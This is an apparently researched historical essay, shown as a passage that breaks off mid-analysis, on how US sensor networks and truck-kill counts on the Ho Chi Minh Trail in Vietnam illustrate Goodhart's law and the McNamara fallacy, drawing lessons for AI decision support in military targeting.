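# What sensor-driven targeting in Vietnam teaches about proxy metrics in AI military decisions

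## Why armies measure progress by substitutes

During the Vietnam War, the United States used electronic sensors, computers and running statistics to choose many of its targets and judge much of its progress. Communist North Vietnam and its guerrilla allies in the South, whom Americans called the Viet Cong, fought the US-backed South Vietnamese government in Saigon. American combat troops landed in 1965 and left by 1973, and North Vietnam won in 1975. Many official figures rose while the war went badly. Military writers have often returned to that record, and they have a new reason to now that armed forces use artificial intelligence to find and rank targets, including in Gaza and the 2026 war on Iran. This software also relies on what machines can detect and count.

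### A war without a front line

In the Second World War, armies fought along a front line, so a newspaper map gave a fair idea of who was winning. Vietnam had no front line, and American troops could clear a village in the morning and lose it once they left. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, notes that territory held, distance covered and cities occupied meant little in such a war, and that the number of enemy dead came to look like a better sign of progress.

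Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted figures on the war's progress. His memoir, *In Retrospect* (McNamara and VanDeMark, 1995), describes a rule he had followed since his years at Harvard: a manager who has set an objective and a plan must also monitor the plan, then revise it or change the objective if it is failing. He accepted that Vietnam offered nothing "as unambiguous as a front line", but he was convinced that other variables would show success or failure. So the Pentagon counted targets destroyed in North Vietnam, traffic on the enemy's supply route, prisoners, captured weapons and enemy bodies.

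The habit went back to the Second World War, when McNamara served in a "statistical control" team that gathered reports from around the world on American airpower. McNamara and VanDeMark recall that the team's head thought the data could help win the war if commanders used them intelligently. McNamara later worked at the Ford Motor Company and brought its management methods to the Pentagon. According to Gallitelli, he reorganised the Pentagon's budget around missions and introduced systems analysis, which compares military options by their cost and measured effect.

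The rule itself is hard to dispute, because a commander who refuses to measure anything has only his impressions. Numbers have also been useful in studying conventional war. Gallitelli cites work by the analyst Christopher Lawrence on 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, which found that force ratios, rates of advance and casualty estimates helped explain who won. Part of McNamara's difficulty was bad data. South Vietnamese units sent in inaccurate reports, which McNamara and VanDeMark attribute sometimes to deliberate deception, sometimes to optimism and sometimes to the difficulty of the job. But McNamara also had to decide what the numbers represented, and more accurate reports would not have settled that.

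### Attrition and the crossover point

General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam from 1964 to 1968, pursued a strategy of attrition, which meant destroying the enemy's people and equipment faster than the enemy could replace them. He called the moment when losses would begin to exceed replacements the crossover point.

Let L be the enemy's losses in a month, R the fighters recruited inside South Vietnam, and I the soldiers who came down from the North. The enemy's strength then changed each month by R + I − L. The crossover point was where L exceeded the highest R + I that the enemy could sustain. That maximum is harder to know than the number of men the enemy actually sent, because it depends on how many more they could have sent.

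The figures for 1966 left it unclear whether the enemy was losing soldiers faster than it replaced them. In a memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson that year, reprinted in *Reading the American Past*, McNamara put enemy deaths at more than 60,000 a year, "allowing for possible exaggeration in reports". *Reconsidering American Strategy in Vietnam* (Daddis, 2024) gives the American command's estimate of infiltration for 1966 as some 48,400 soldiers, and perhaps another 25,600 for whom firm intelligence was lacking. Losses exceeded infiltration by about 12,000 if only the first group is counted, but infiltration exceeded losses by about 14,000 if both are. Neither total includes the people the Viet Cong recruited in the South.

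In the spring of 1967 Westmoreland concluded that American forces had reached the crossover point. The CIA disagreed, reporting in May that the enemy's main forces were still growing and could probably hold their overall strength through the coming year. McNamara and VanDeMark concede that the CIA was right. They add that in a jungle war the enemy largely controlled his own casualties, because he chose where, when and how long to fight. This damages the strategy more than any error in the count, since the enemy could lower his casualties by avoiding battle, and a crossover reached in a quiet season might have shown only that he was resting.

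Historians disagree about how much of Westmoreland's strategy was attrition. Daddis argues that critics have caricatured the strategy. He says Westmoreland used the word "attrition" partly to warn that the war would be long, and that his three-phase plan was to halt the losses by the end of 1965, then go on the offensive while extending pacification (securing villages and winning them for the government), and finally destroy the insurgency. The offensives were meant to shield South Vietnamese troops while they protected the population. The aim Washington set in March 1964 was also political, a "stable and independent noncommunist government" in Saigon.

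Daddis makes a good case about what Westmoreland intended, but in one way his argument weakens the case for using the figures to measure progress. If the goal was a stable government, a count of enemy dead measured progress only indirectly. Deaths had to reduce enemy strength, lower enemy strength had to make villages safer, and safer villages had to become loyal. McNamara saw this gap at the time. In a 1966 memorandum, he called the large number of enemy killed the one thing "demonstrably going for us", but he saw no reasonable way to end the war soon because military success was not breaking enemy morale or producing political gains for Saigon.

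### The Ho Chi Minh Trail

Much of the I in that sum came down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a web of roads, tracks and footpaths that ran from North Vietnam through the mountains of Laos and Cambodia into the South. In 1965 alone, Daddis reports, North Vietnam sent seven regiments and twenty separate battalions along it. Weapons, ammunition and other supplies travelled the same way. The United States carried out a long air campaign of interdiction against the Trail, which meant attacking supplies and troops on their way to the battlefield. A network of electronic sensors in Laos supplied many of the targets.

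In January 1966 McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, estimated that North Vietnam and the Viet Cong could increase their combat battalions by half that year and supply this larger force with only 140 tons a day from outside. That was no more than 70 percent of what the Trail could carry, so its capacity was at least 200 tons a day. If the North sent 200 tons, American aircraft would have to stop more than 60 tons every day before any unit in the South went short. At four tons to a truck, the North could lose fifteen full trucks a day with no effect on the fighting. McNamara recommended raising American troop strength to 368,000 and expanding the air campaign, but warned Johnson in the same memorandum that bombing could reduce the flow of supplies but not stop it.

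### Proxy metrics and two warnings about them

The number of trucks destroyed was a proxy metric, something measurable that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. The goal was to reduce the supplies reaching the battlefield, which nobody could measure directly at the far end of the Trail. Similarly, an education ministry wants children to learn, but learning is hard to observe, so it looks at exam results. At first the results may track learning quite well. Then, as Radix UK's *Big data* observes, teachers begin to teach to the test and results improve year after year. Even if nobody cheats, the ministry can no longer tell how much of the improvement is learning.

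Economists know this as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, a British monetary economist. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the quantity of money. Each bank chose the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen as targets, though the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 might explain some of it. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, for which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper *Problems of Monetary Management*, he remarked that any regular pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

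Goodhart meant his law as a throwaway line, based on limited observations and no deeper theory. The version most people now quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is catchier and more absolute, since Goodhart claimed only a tendency. Researchers have since distinguished several mechanisms that produce this tendency.

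Two refinements to Goodhart's law matter for war. First, *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns real statistical relationships that depend on the institutions in place when the data was collected. Even a sound relationship may disappear when people change how they work. Second, Goodhart himself adds that the authorities who set a target adjust their behaviour, as do the people being measured. *Goodhart's law* notes that these authorities often want to show success, and may hold back when they notice that someone is manipulating the result. A headquarters can therefore have as much reason as a platoon to accept a figure that exaggerates its success.

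The "McNamara fallacy" is a different mistake. Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster, coined the phrase in October 1971 in a speech to sales executives in New York, warning marketing people against trusting numbers too much. He described the mistake in four steps. A manager first measures what is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. He then ignores the rest or gives it an arbitrary value, next assumes it is unimportant, and finally acts as if it did not exist. *Operational data for the risk management of victim operated explosive devices*, a later article on clearing mines and booby traps, uses the phrase to mean relying on metrics and excluding any qualitative context, and links it to the enemy body count.

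A measure can fail in one of these ways and not the other. If every report of enemy dead had been honest and exact, the reporting would not have suffered from Goodhart's law, but the total would still have left out whether the survivors meant to go on fighting. Whether McNamara himself committed the fallacy is less clear than its name implies. McNamara and VanDeMark deny that he tried to quantify everything and hold to a narrower principle, "things you can count, you ought to count". His 1966 memoranda show that he knew morale and politics mattered and that his figures did not capture them, though he went on collecting the figures.

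### The targeting loop

Proxies enter a war at particular points, and it helps to know where. Armed forces divide up targeting in different ways, but seven steps cover it, and the last leads back to the first.

An AI decision support system is software that uses machine learning to find, rank or recommend options, such as targets, for a human who decides. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates military decision support systems to the 1970s, when programmers wrote the rules by hand as elaborate decision trees. Current systems instead learn patterns from large amounts of data. They can contribute to every step of the loop, though much more to some than to others.

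1. Detect. A sensor picks up a sign of activity, such as the sound of an engine on a road at night. Machine-learning models can sift video, audio, heat, seismic and radar signals in quantities that no staff of analysts could get through.
2. Identify. Someone decides what made the sign: an army truck, a farmer's truck or thunder. Image-recognition models can label weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft in live sensor feeds.
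3. Choose. Commanders have more possible targets than aircraft, so they set priorities. Software can combine reports from many sources and put forward a ranked list, which is part of what the US military's Maven Smart System is for.
4. Strike. An aircraft, a gun or a missile attacks. Decision support can suggest which weapon to send; software that steers the weapon itself is another kind of system, and Wood and colleagues treat it separately.
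5. Assess damage. Analysts judge what the strike hit and what effect it had. Models can compare images from before and after, and may in time estimate how an enemy reacts.
6. Report. The result goes up the chain of command, usually as a number with a short text. Vendors advertise large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as a way to draft these briefings and reports.
7. Reallocate. Commanders send aircraft, money and people where the reports promise the best return. Software can rank the options for the next round, and developers can retrain it on the results of the last one.

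The loop depends heavily on damage assessment, because every later step builds on its results. *Modern Solution, Ancient Problem* (DeWees, 2018) explains why those results are so often wrong. It is hard to judge how a strike affected the enemy's intentions, so people tend to answer an easier question instead: what effect they or their superiors wanted, how a simple stereotype of the enemy would react, or what they can see here and now. DeWees, then a US Air Force captain, thought AI could help, because a program trained to measure fear in an enemy's voice would not quietly change its standard after a battle to give superiors good news.

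That is a real advantage over a staff officer who is tired and worried about his career, but it addresses only one source of error. People still have to choose what to measure, such as fear in a voice, and a program will apply a bad proxy as consistently as a good one. DeWees acknowledges that algorithms trained only on outcomes favourable to the United States would be prone to bias. If developers then retrain the software on its own damage reports, an error at step five becomes part of the data used at step one.

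We therefore need to answer three questions using the evidence from Vietnam and from the systems now in use. Do the people and machines in the loop end up working toward the measure instead of the goal? Can an enemy who learns what the sensors respond to feed them false signals? When the loop fails, do commanders find out, or do the reports they receive hide the failure?

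## How sensors turned truck traffic into targets

By the summer of 1966 McNamara had lost faith in Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam that had begun in early 1965. He wanted a way to attack men and supplies on the Ho Chi Minh Trail itself. The result was Igloo White, a system of sensors, relay aircraft and computers that covered the Trail in Laos from December 1967 until the end of 1972. It supplied targets for Commando Hunt, a series of seven air campaigns between November 1968 and the spring of 1972. Igloo White detected many trucks, but most detections never led to an air strike, and the sensors covered only roads the Americans already knew about.

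### The Jason proposal

The idea began with Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who sometimes advised the Pentagon. In January 1966 he suggested a barrier of mines and barbed wire across Vietnam and Laos as an alternative to bombing the North. Senior commanders disliked it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), the Joint Chiefs thought that clearing and securing the ground would require six or seven divisions and could take four years.

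McNamara took the idea to the Jasons, a group of university scientists who did short studies for the Pentagon, but he had largely made up his mind already. Nalty (2005) writes in *The War against Trucks*, the Air Force's history of the campaign, that McNamara had funded Army research on the barrier and decided to test it before the scientists reported.

The Jasons concluded that bombing the North had no measurable direct effect on its ability to support the war in the South, and proposed an "air-supported barrier" instead. Aircraft would drop acoustic sensors, adapted from a type the Navy used against submarines, along the Trail. They would also scatter thousands of aspirin-sized "gravel" mines that made a noise under a boot or a tyre. The sensors would broadcast the noise to an aircraft overhead, which would relay it to a control centre. Analysts there would use a chart of the sensors' positions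 to locate the movement and send aircraft to attack it.

The scientists estimated the cost at about $800 million, not counting aircraft. They warned that the enemy could trick the sensors or find new routes, and that results would be slow to appear because supplies already on the way would keep the war going for a time. The warning was fair, but it also meant that a disappointing first season would be weak evidence of whether the system worked.

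McNamara ordered work on the barrier to begin in September 1966. Part of it was to be a line of manned strongpoints just south of the demilitarised zone, the strip between North and South Vietnam. North Vietnamese artillery fire stopped most of that work early in 1968. The electronic part, in Laos, began operating on 1 December 1967. Its mines were useless because the damp soon ruined the explosive. Colonel Roland McCoskrie, who commanded an air wing in Thailand, drove a staff car over some of them without setting any off.

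Without the mines, the sensors had little chance of detecting soldiers on foot, and planners knew too little about the soldiers' trails to place sensors well. As a result, the system found mainly trucks for most of the time it operated, although it was meant to find troops as well.

### From a passing truck to a radio signal

Suppose a truck carrying ammunition south enters Laos after dark in the dry season. Its driver will go only as far as the next station, because the North Vietnamese divided the Trail into segments and assigned each group of drivers to one. On the way he passes a string of sensors. Aircraft dropped these five or six at a time so that at least three would survive and work.

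The most common sensor, the Adsid, detected vibrations in the ground. It fell like a dart and buried its nose in the soil, leaving only an antenna showing. A truck would set it off, but so could thunder, rain, wind or frogs. Acoustic sensors, many of which hung from trees by their parachutes, picked up engines and voices up to a kilometre away. They heard sound from every direction, so an analyst had to know the local roads to work out where it came from. Lee Burcham, a colonel who chose targets from sensor data, recalled that voices on a tape might turn out to be radio interference from an air base in Thailand or the Saigon police.

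The sensors' signals were too weak to reach the control centre in Thailand, so converted airliners circled day and night to relay them. *Igloo White, July 1968* (Caine, 1970), a wartime Air Force study, reports that the early system lost 40 to 60 percent of its data to radio interference, faulty equipment on the aircraft and overloading at the centre. By early 1969 the loss had fallen to about 17 percent.

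Losses on this scale mattered because an analyst needed several signals to recognise one truck. Suppose that three sensors each send a single signal and that signals go missing at random. All three arrive 12.5 percent of the time if half the signals are lost, and 57 percent of the time if 17 percent are lost. Real sensors could signal more than once as a truck went by, so the true rates were probably higher.

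The signals that survived reached the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand near the Laotian border. Task Force Alpha, the Air Force unit that ran the center, had about 400 people and eventually two IBM 360/65 computers, among the most powerful of the day. Analysts received a new printout every five minutes. Leonard Sullivan, a Pentagon research official who visited in May 1968, wrote of "the beauty and majesty of the Task Force Alpha temple". But the enemy's only known response to the truck sensors had been to add antiaircraft guns, and Sullivan wondered whether an enemy reacting with so little urgency was really losing supplies.

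### Predicting where the truck would be

At the centre, an analyst looked for sensors going off one after another in the order a vehicle would pass them. Thunder might set off a whole string at about the same moment, but a truck would take several minutes to travel along it. The analyst could work out the truck's direction from the order of the signals and its speed from the time between them.

In this invented example, three sensors lie 400 metres apart along a road. A truck sets them off at 10.00, 10.02 and 10.04 p.m. It has covered 800 metres in four minutes, so it is moving at 200 metres a minute, or 12 kilometres an hour. The analyst picks a point on the road 3 kilometres beyond the third sensor. The truck needs 3,000 ÷ 200 = 15 minutes to get there, so the bombs should land at 10.19.

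Small mistakes grow while the aircraft is on its way. If the driver slows to 10 kilometres an hour after the third sensor, he will be 500 metres short of the point at 10.19. If he keeps a steady speed but the third sensor landed 80 metres further along the road than the chart shows, the truck was actually moving at 220 metres a minute and will be 380 metres past the point at 10.19.

Such mistakes were hard to avoid. Nalty notes that a fast jet over defended jungle could hardly drop every sensor exactly where planners wanted it. Standard maps of southern Laos were wrong by several thousand metres in places, though the Air Force had begun to correct them by 1971.

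The Air Force called its method of bombing predicted points Commando Bolt. Aircraft laid long strings of sensors beside roads in heavily defended areas, and strike aircraft circled nearby at night or in bad weather. When the sensors detected trucks, a computer at Nakhon Phanom estimated when the trucks would pass fixed points along the string, and a crew bombed one of those points at the estimated time. Many crews didn't need to see the trucks because they found the point with loran, a navigation system that located an aircraft by the arrival times of radio signals sent from the ground. If no trucks came while a crew was circling, the crew bombed another target from a list that Task Force Alpha drew up each day.

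Brigadier General William Evans, who oversaw the use of sensors for the Air Force, explained in February 1971 that ground sensors could not locate each truck precisely. Aircraft therefore dropped weapons that covered a whole zone. Bombing by loran was also imprecise. In tests with the older equipment, half the bombs fell more than about 150 metres from the aiming point. During the 1970–71 season, F-4 fighter-bombers released their weapons from 15,000 feet, and Task Force Alpha complained that the height reduced accuracy. The wing that flew the F-4s saw little difference and asked to release from 17,000 feet.

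Crews often did not know what they had hit. Weather completely hid the results of nearly 40 percent of Commando Bolt strikes on trucks between July 1970 and March 1971. Major General Alton Slay was in charge of operations at Seventh Air Force, the Saigon headquarters that ran the air war over southern Laos. In 1972 he doubted that anyone could prove Commando Bolt had "killed a single truck". The strikes may have destroyed trucks, but the centre would usually not have found out if the bombs had landed on an empty road, so it could learn little from its mistakes.

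### How few detections reached an aircraft

Commando Bolt handled only part of the traffic. For the rest, someone at Nakhon Phanom had to pass a report to someone who could send an aircraft, and this step lost more detections than the radio relay did.

In the first trials, between December 1967 and March 1968, the centre nominated 4,665 possible targets. Aircrews did not look for about half of them because of bad weather, a shortage of aircraft and heavy fighting elsewhere. They confirmed 547, or 12 percent of all those nominated, and made 282 attacks.

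Westmoreland's headquarters was not worried. Its evaluation concluded that the number of trucks detected and attacked did not matter at this stage, as long as the sensors responded, the aircraft relayed the signals and the analysts produced usable reports. Those criteria were reasonable for trying out new equipment, but they did not measure whether fewer supplies were getting through. Even the equipment trial was easy, because the roads were so crowded that pilots sometimes reported 150 to 250 trucks in a single night.

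Figures for the 1969–70 dry season cover every truck movement that Task Force Alpha processed, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The Air Force estimated that the centre reported only 4 percent of these movements to the airborne command post, a converted transport plane whose controllers directed aircraft to targets. The controllers passed about one-eighth of those reports to an aircraft, so about 5 of every 1,000 detected movements reached an aircraft by this route.

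Much of this loss was deliberate. The centre produced far more reports than the command post could handle, so it sent only the most promising. The Jasons had imagined that the centre would find trucks and direct the strikes itself. General William Momyer, who commanded Seventh Air Force until the middle of 1968, objected that he had one pool of aircraft for the whole war and might need them anywhere at short notice. His objection was reasonable, because the Trail competed for aircraft with battles in which American troops were dying. Task Force Alpha did direct some aircraft during the first Commando Hunt campaign, but before the season ended Seventh Air Force had put the airborne command post back between Task Force Alpha and the aircraft.

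In October 1970 the centre began giving traffic reports directly to aircraft over the Trail. In March and April 1971 it passed on about 30 percent of detected movements to aircraft, Commando Bolt or the command post. It did not pass on the other 70 percent because no aircraft was nearby or those nearby were busy. Crews reported many successes after these warnings, but nobody knew how many of the same trucks they would have found without them.

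Detections that did not lead to a strike could still be useful, because analysts used the accumulated records to find truck parks, work out traffic patterns and choose stretches of road to bomb. After the first Commando Hunt campaign, Seventh Air Force collected 159 responses from aircrew, controllers and staff, some of whom worked at Task Force Alpha. Of these, 73 percent called the centre's contribution valuable or highly valuable. But only 27 percent said the sensors were the main influence on their own planning, while 56 percent named visual reconnaissance.

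### Roads without sensors

All of these percentages are based on trucks that the sensors detected. They leave out trucks on roads without sensors, which the Air Force had no direct way to count.

Project CHECO's *Igloo White, January 1970*, another of the Air Force's wartime studies, includes an April 1971 estimate that sensor strings covered 3.5 percent of the Laotian roads that trucks could use. The share of trucks detected could have been higher, since a single string can count all the traffic on a long road. But someone had to find the road, from a photograph, a pilot's sighting or a patrol, before anyone could put sensors beside it. The North Vietnamese hid roads under trellises of vines and cut branches. At the height of the bombing, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports, they were building a mile or two of new road every day. The network may eventually have reached 12,000 miles of roads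 and trails.

A gap in sensor coverage can make bombing look effective when traffic has not fallen. If 100 trucks drive south each night, 60 on roads with sensors and 40 on roads without, the centre counts 60. After a month of bombing, 30 of the counted drivers switch to a hidden road without sensors. The centre now counts 30, and the campaign seems to have halved the traffic, though 100 trucks still get through. More sensitive sensors on the old roads would not correct the figure, because those 30 trucks no longer use them.

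The system could sometimes reveal an unmapped road. When bombs had cut a road but sensors beyond the cut kept detecting trucks, analysts sent aircraft to photograph the area because they knew the North Vietnamese had built a bypass. This worked only where the new road rejoined one that had sensors, so a separate route all the way to South Vietnam would have produced no signal. Rivers were hard to monitor, and Task Force Alpha lacked the information to plan a systematic attack on the foot trails until late 1971.

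On 30 March 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and heavy artillery. Some of the invading force came across the demilitarised zone, where sensors in Laos could not have detected it, but other units attacked from bases along the Trail. General Lucius Clay, the Air Force's commander in the Pacific, asked how the service had missed "so many of the enemy tanks, trucks, and artillery".

C. V. Sturdevant, an analyst at Clay's headquarters, replied in May that the mistake was to assume the sensors covered the road network well enough. He did not think the sensors themselves had failed. Much of the equipment, he said, had probably come at least part of the way on roads that the Air Force did not know about. There were also the waterways, and a web of bicycle paths and footpaths that nobody had pieced together. "We should have recognized," he told Clay, that the sensors "covered only a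 portion of the total available output system", meaning the routes out of Laos into South Vietnam.

Sturdevant could hardly prove this, since nobody could list the unknown roads. His explanation also reflected well on the equipment, but it fits the rest of the record. Nalty writes that routine surveillance had revealed unsuspected parts of the network every dry season. The analysts therefore had regular evidence that their map was incomplete, and they could have treated their traffic figures as a minimum.

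Sturdevant thought that sensors could have detected a build-up like the one in 1972, but only if patrols and aircraft had first found most of the roads and trails. The Air Force would also have needed many more sensors and a much larger centre to handle the signals. He concluded that doing this in southern Laos would have meant losing far too many lives and spending far too much money.

### Why the sensors worked better at Khe Sanh

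The same equipment had worked well in early 1968 at Khe Sanh, a US Marine base in the far north-west of South Vietnam. North Vietnamese troops surrounded the base in January, and the Air Force broke off its tests on the Trail to send sensors there.

During one night attack, sensors detected troops moving towards a hilltop outpost, and the marines credited the data for an artillery barrage that stopped them. Part of the same force apparently turned aside, crossed ground that had no sensors and stormed a different position, where the marines drove it back only after fierce fighting. Although this was a single incident, it is unusually good evidence because the marines faced the same force both with and without warning from the sensors.

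Colonel David Lownds, who commanded the base, called the sensors a valuable tool, though not a "panacea". He especially liked that they did the work of outposts his men would otherwise have had to hold. Westmoreland's command went further in an evaluation quoted by Caine, calling the system "instrumental" in directing the air and artillery strikes that broke the siege. Westmoreland gave most of the credit to the B-52 bombers. Both assessments could be true, since bombers need targets, but it is hard to say how much the sensors added.

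Khe Sanh was a much easier problem than the Trail. The defenders knew where the enemy was trying to go, and their guns could already reach the few ways to get there. The marines would soon find out if a warning was false or if an attack came without one. On the Trail, analysts were looking for trucks that might be anywhere in a large forest, and they seldom saw what happened after a strike.

Some officials recognised the sensors' limits at the time. Seymour Deitchman, a Pentagon scientist who had taken part in the Jason study, visited the centre at Nakhon Phanom in March 1968. Staff there told him that the sensors around Khe Sanh were working far better than anyone had expected and could estimate the size of a group of men to the nearest hundred. But the sensors could not measure how much damage shelling did to those men, and Deitchman thought the centre had done nothing to stop supplies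 moving south. Brigadier General George Keegan, Seventh Air Force's intelligence chief, worried that success at Khe Sanh would lead people to overestimate how well sensors could find troops elsewhere.

### The cost and Westmoreland's forecast

Nalty puts the cost of the sensors, computers and other surveillance equipment at $1.68 billion, about twice the Jasons' estimate. Laser-guided bombs and changes to aircraft added $450 million, and running the system cost about $200 million a year. The total is uncertain because he also writes that the system cost at least as much to operate as to set up, but five years at $200 million a year comes to only $1 billion.

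The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed the sensors in 1971. *Cost and Effectiveness of Electronic Sensor and Surveillance Systems* puts their cost at $1.4 billion for the four budget years to 1970 and another $219.7 million for 1971. These sums cover sensors throughout Southeast Asia, including those that guarded American bases. GAO thought it likely that the sensors had saved American lives and helped destroy enemy vehicles and supplies, but it could not tell how many lives or how much damage. It saw no feasible way to evaluate the systems objectively and left the government and Congress to decide whether to buy more.

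Westmoreland had once called the barrier "a noble idea" but "highly theoretical", and he insisted in his memoirs that no fence "would be foolproof without men to cover it by fire". Yet in October 1969, as the Army's chief of staff, he told the Association of the United States Army that the country was no more than ten years from an automated battlefield. He said that data links, computers and automated fire control would locate, track and target enemy forces almost instantly, and that the Army would no longer need such large forces to pin the enemy down. By 1971, according to GAO, the Army was planning an "Integrated Battlefield Control System" that would combine sensors, communications, computers and the direction of fire.

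## How air strikes became a count of destroyed trucks

Seventh Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in southern Laos over four dry seasons. According to Nalty, more than 19,000 of those claims came from the 1970–71 season. Hardly anyone on the American side inspected these trucks. Crews mostly counted flashes in the dark, and for most of that season gunship crews could record a truck as destroyed when it had neither burned nor exploded. The total was almost certainly far too high. Whether the bombing kept supplies from reaching South Vietnam is a separate question, and some officers who distrusted the truck figures believed it did.

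### What a crew could see at night

AC-130 gunship crews claimed more trucks than the crews of any other aircraft. The AC-130 was a transport plane with guns pointing out of its left side, and the pilot circled left to keep them on the target. *Fixed Wing Gunships in SEA* (Cole, 1971), an Air Force study of gunships in Southeast Asia, describes how the crew worked. One operator used a receiver that could detect a running engine through cloud and leaves. Others then found the truck with a low-light or heat-sensing camera. The crew fired 40-millimetre shells from about 9,500 feet and watched their screens.

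A flash on the screen might mean that a shell had burst on the truck or on the road beside it. A secondary explosion, meaning a further blast or fire after the strike, was better evidence because it suggested that fuel or ammunition had ignited. But it was still better evidence of the cargo than of the truck's condition, since ammunition might explode many times and rice might not explode at all.

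Between October 1970 and April 1971, AC-130 crews claimed 12,741 trucks destroyed or damaged, 61 percent of the claims by all aircraft. In the first three months of 1971, they flew only 3 percent of Seventh Air Force's strike and armed reconnaissance missions. A counting error by this small group of crews would therefore distort the figure for the whole campaign.

Crews of fast jets saw much less. On Commando Bolt missions during the same season, they made 2,586 strikes on moving trucks and reported 338 trucks destroyed, about one for every eight strikes, along with 1,460 secondary explosions and fires. Analysts thought these reports were probably too low because weather had hidden many results, while General Slay doubted that there was proof of even one kill. Both could be right, because a crew that cannot see the ground will fail to see some of its hits and have no proof of the others.

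### The gunship crews' rule

Under a Seventh Air Force regulation of February 1970, a truck counted as destroyed, broadly, if a strike had left it unusable and beyond repair. The signs included visible flames and a mass of twisted metal. A truck counted as damaged if it had lost parts such as a wheel or the bonnet, had overturned without catching fire, or had stopped and obviously could not go on.

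In late 1970 AC-130 crews began using a looser rule, which no higher headquarters had ordered. They counted a truck as destroyed if a 40-millimetre shell hit it directly, whether or not anything burned, and as damaged if the shell landed "one mil" low. A mil is an angle that spans about a thousandth of the distance to the target, so at 12,000 feet such a shell missed by roughly 12 feet.

The crews had some reason for confidence. Only one AC-130 had carried 40-millimetre guns the season before, and now all of them did. The crews were also testing a shell with a metal lining that helped start fires. In a combat trial in early 1971, they reported destroying one truck for every 16 of the new shells fired, compared with one for every 51 of the old ones. But they judged the results from the air, so the trial could not show what state the trucks were in afterwards.

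Cole gives the example of a shell hitting the bed of a truck loaded with bags of rice. The rice would probably absorb most of the blast, and the aircrew would report the truck as destroyed when it was probably only damaged.

The record of explosions also suggests that the rule inflated the count. In the 1969–70 season crews claimed about 10,000 trucks and reported about 22,000 secondary explosions and fires, or 2.2 for each truck. In 1970–71 they claimed almost 21,000 trucks but reported only about 16,300 explosions and fires, or 0.8 for each truck. Between February and March 1971 the number of trucks that AC-130 crews reported destroyed rose by 57 percent, from 2,126 to 3,339, while the explosions and fires they reported fell by 21 percent. The rule explains much of the difference, because most of the trucks that the gunships "destroyed" that season had taken a direct hit without exploding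 or burning. The trucks may also have been carrying less fuel and ammunition.

Not every officer knew that crews were counting this way. Nalty quotes Colonel William Fairbrother, who commanded a special operations wing and was sure that the claims were true because "if the thing didn't blow or burn", it wasn't a kill. That may have been the practice in his own wing, but the AC-130s belonged to the 8th Tactical Fighter Wing.

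### Firing at scrapped trucks

By the spring of 1971 the claims were hard to believe. An Air Force liaison officer reported that if the intelligence figures were correct, North Vietnam "should be out of rolling stock", yet the trucks kept coming. On 28 April the commander of Seventh Air Force met his staff and some of the AC-130 crews in Saigon. They concluded that the crews had reported honestly but that the rule for counting a truck as destroyed was flawed. From 1 May, gunship crews could count a truck as destroyed only if it exploded or kept burning. Any other direct hit counted as damage, and near misses no longer counted.

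The Air Force ran a test on 12 May, after it had changed the rule. An AC-130 fired at eight scrapped American army trucks on a range at Bien Hoa, near Saigon. Some had their engines running and two carried fuel. The crew hit seven, and the two with fuel burned. Direct hits caused anything from a repairable hole to extensive damage. Near misses did little except puncture tyres.

This result supported the new rule, but it came from one small test on muddy ground, and mud smothers the blast of a shell that falls short. Cole points out that the roads in Laos were not always muddy and that crews had sometimes destroyed trucks with shells that missed by three or four mils. The new rule may therefore have excluded some real damage.

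The Air Force already had similar evidence. On 5 March its Aeronautical Systems Division, which developed the gunships, had sent out the results of other firing tests. The division classed a truck as damaged, not destroyed, if a shell hit it without causing a secondary explosion. By its definition, 90 percent of "damaged" trucks would need more than an hour to repair, so a damaged truck could be back on the road the next night. Gunship crews still kept their old rule for almost two more months.

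Seventh Air Force did not formally correct the season's record, but it did estimate what AC-130 crews would have reported under the new rule.

| AC-130 claims, 1970–71 | As reported | Under the new rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Destroyed | 10,112 | 4,595 |
| Damaged | 2,629 | 6,137 |
| Total | 12,741 | 10,732 |

The number of trucks counted as destroyed fell by more than half, but most of those trucks were reclassified as damaged. The season's total for all aircraft combined destroyed and damaged trucks, so it stayed near 19,000. Nalty puts the cut in that total at 1,500, while the gunship figures imply about 2,000. An official who followed only the total would have thought the correction was minor.

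### The search for wrecks

The Air Force also tried to photograph the trucks it had hit. During the 1969–70 season, strike units sent a reconnaissance wing the locations of 4,747 claimed kills. The wing got good photographs of most of the sites and confirmed 171 kills, or 3.6 percent of the claims. Its commander accepted that some of the locations were wrong, that trees hid some wrecks and that the North Vietnamese dragged others under cover. He still thought the wing should have found many more.

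AC-130 crews also tried to record their screens on videotape. Specialists studying the tapes could verify no more than half of the reported hits, partly because fires and explosions blinded the cameras. The tapes could show a shell hitting a truck, while the photographs could show a wreck still there later. Neither could prove the unconfirmed claims false, but they did not confirm the count either. Seventh Air Force had no better source of ground truth, meaning independent evidence of what had happened.

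### Whether the fleet could have survived

Arithmetic was an easier way to check the count. Analysts at Task Force Alpha estimated in 1971 that about 3,375 trucks were operating in southern Laos at any one time. The 1970–71 campaign lasted 203 days, from 10 October to 30 April. If crews hit 19,000 trucks in that time, they hit about 94 a day. At that rate, they would have hit the equivalent of the whole fleet every 36 days (3,375 ÷ 94), or between five and six times in the season.

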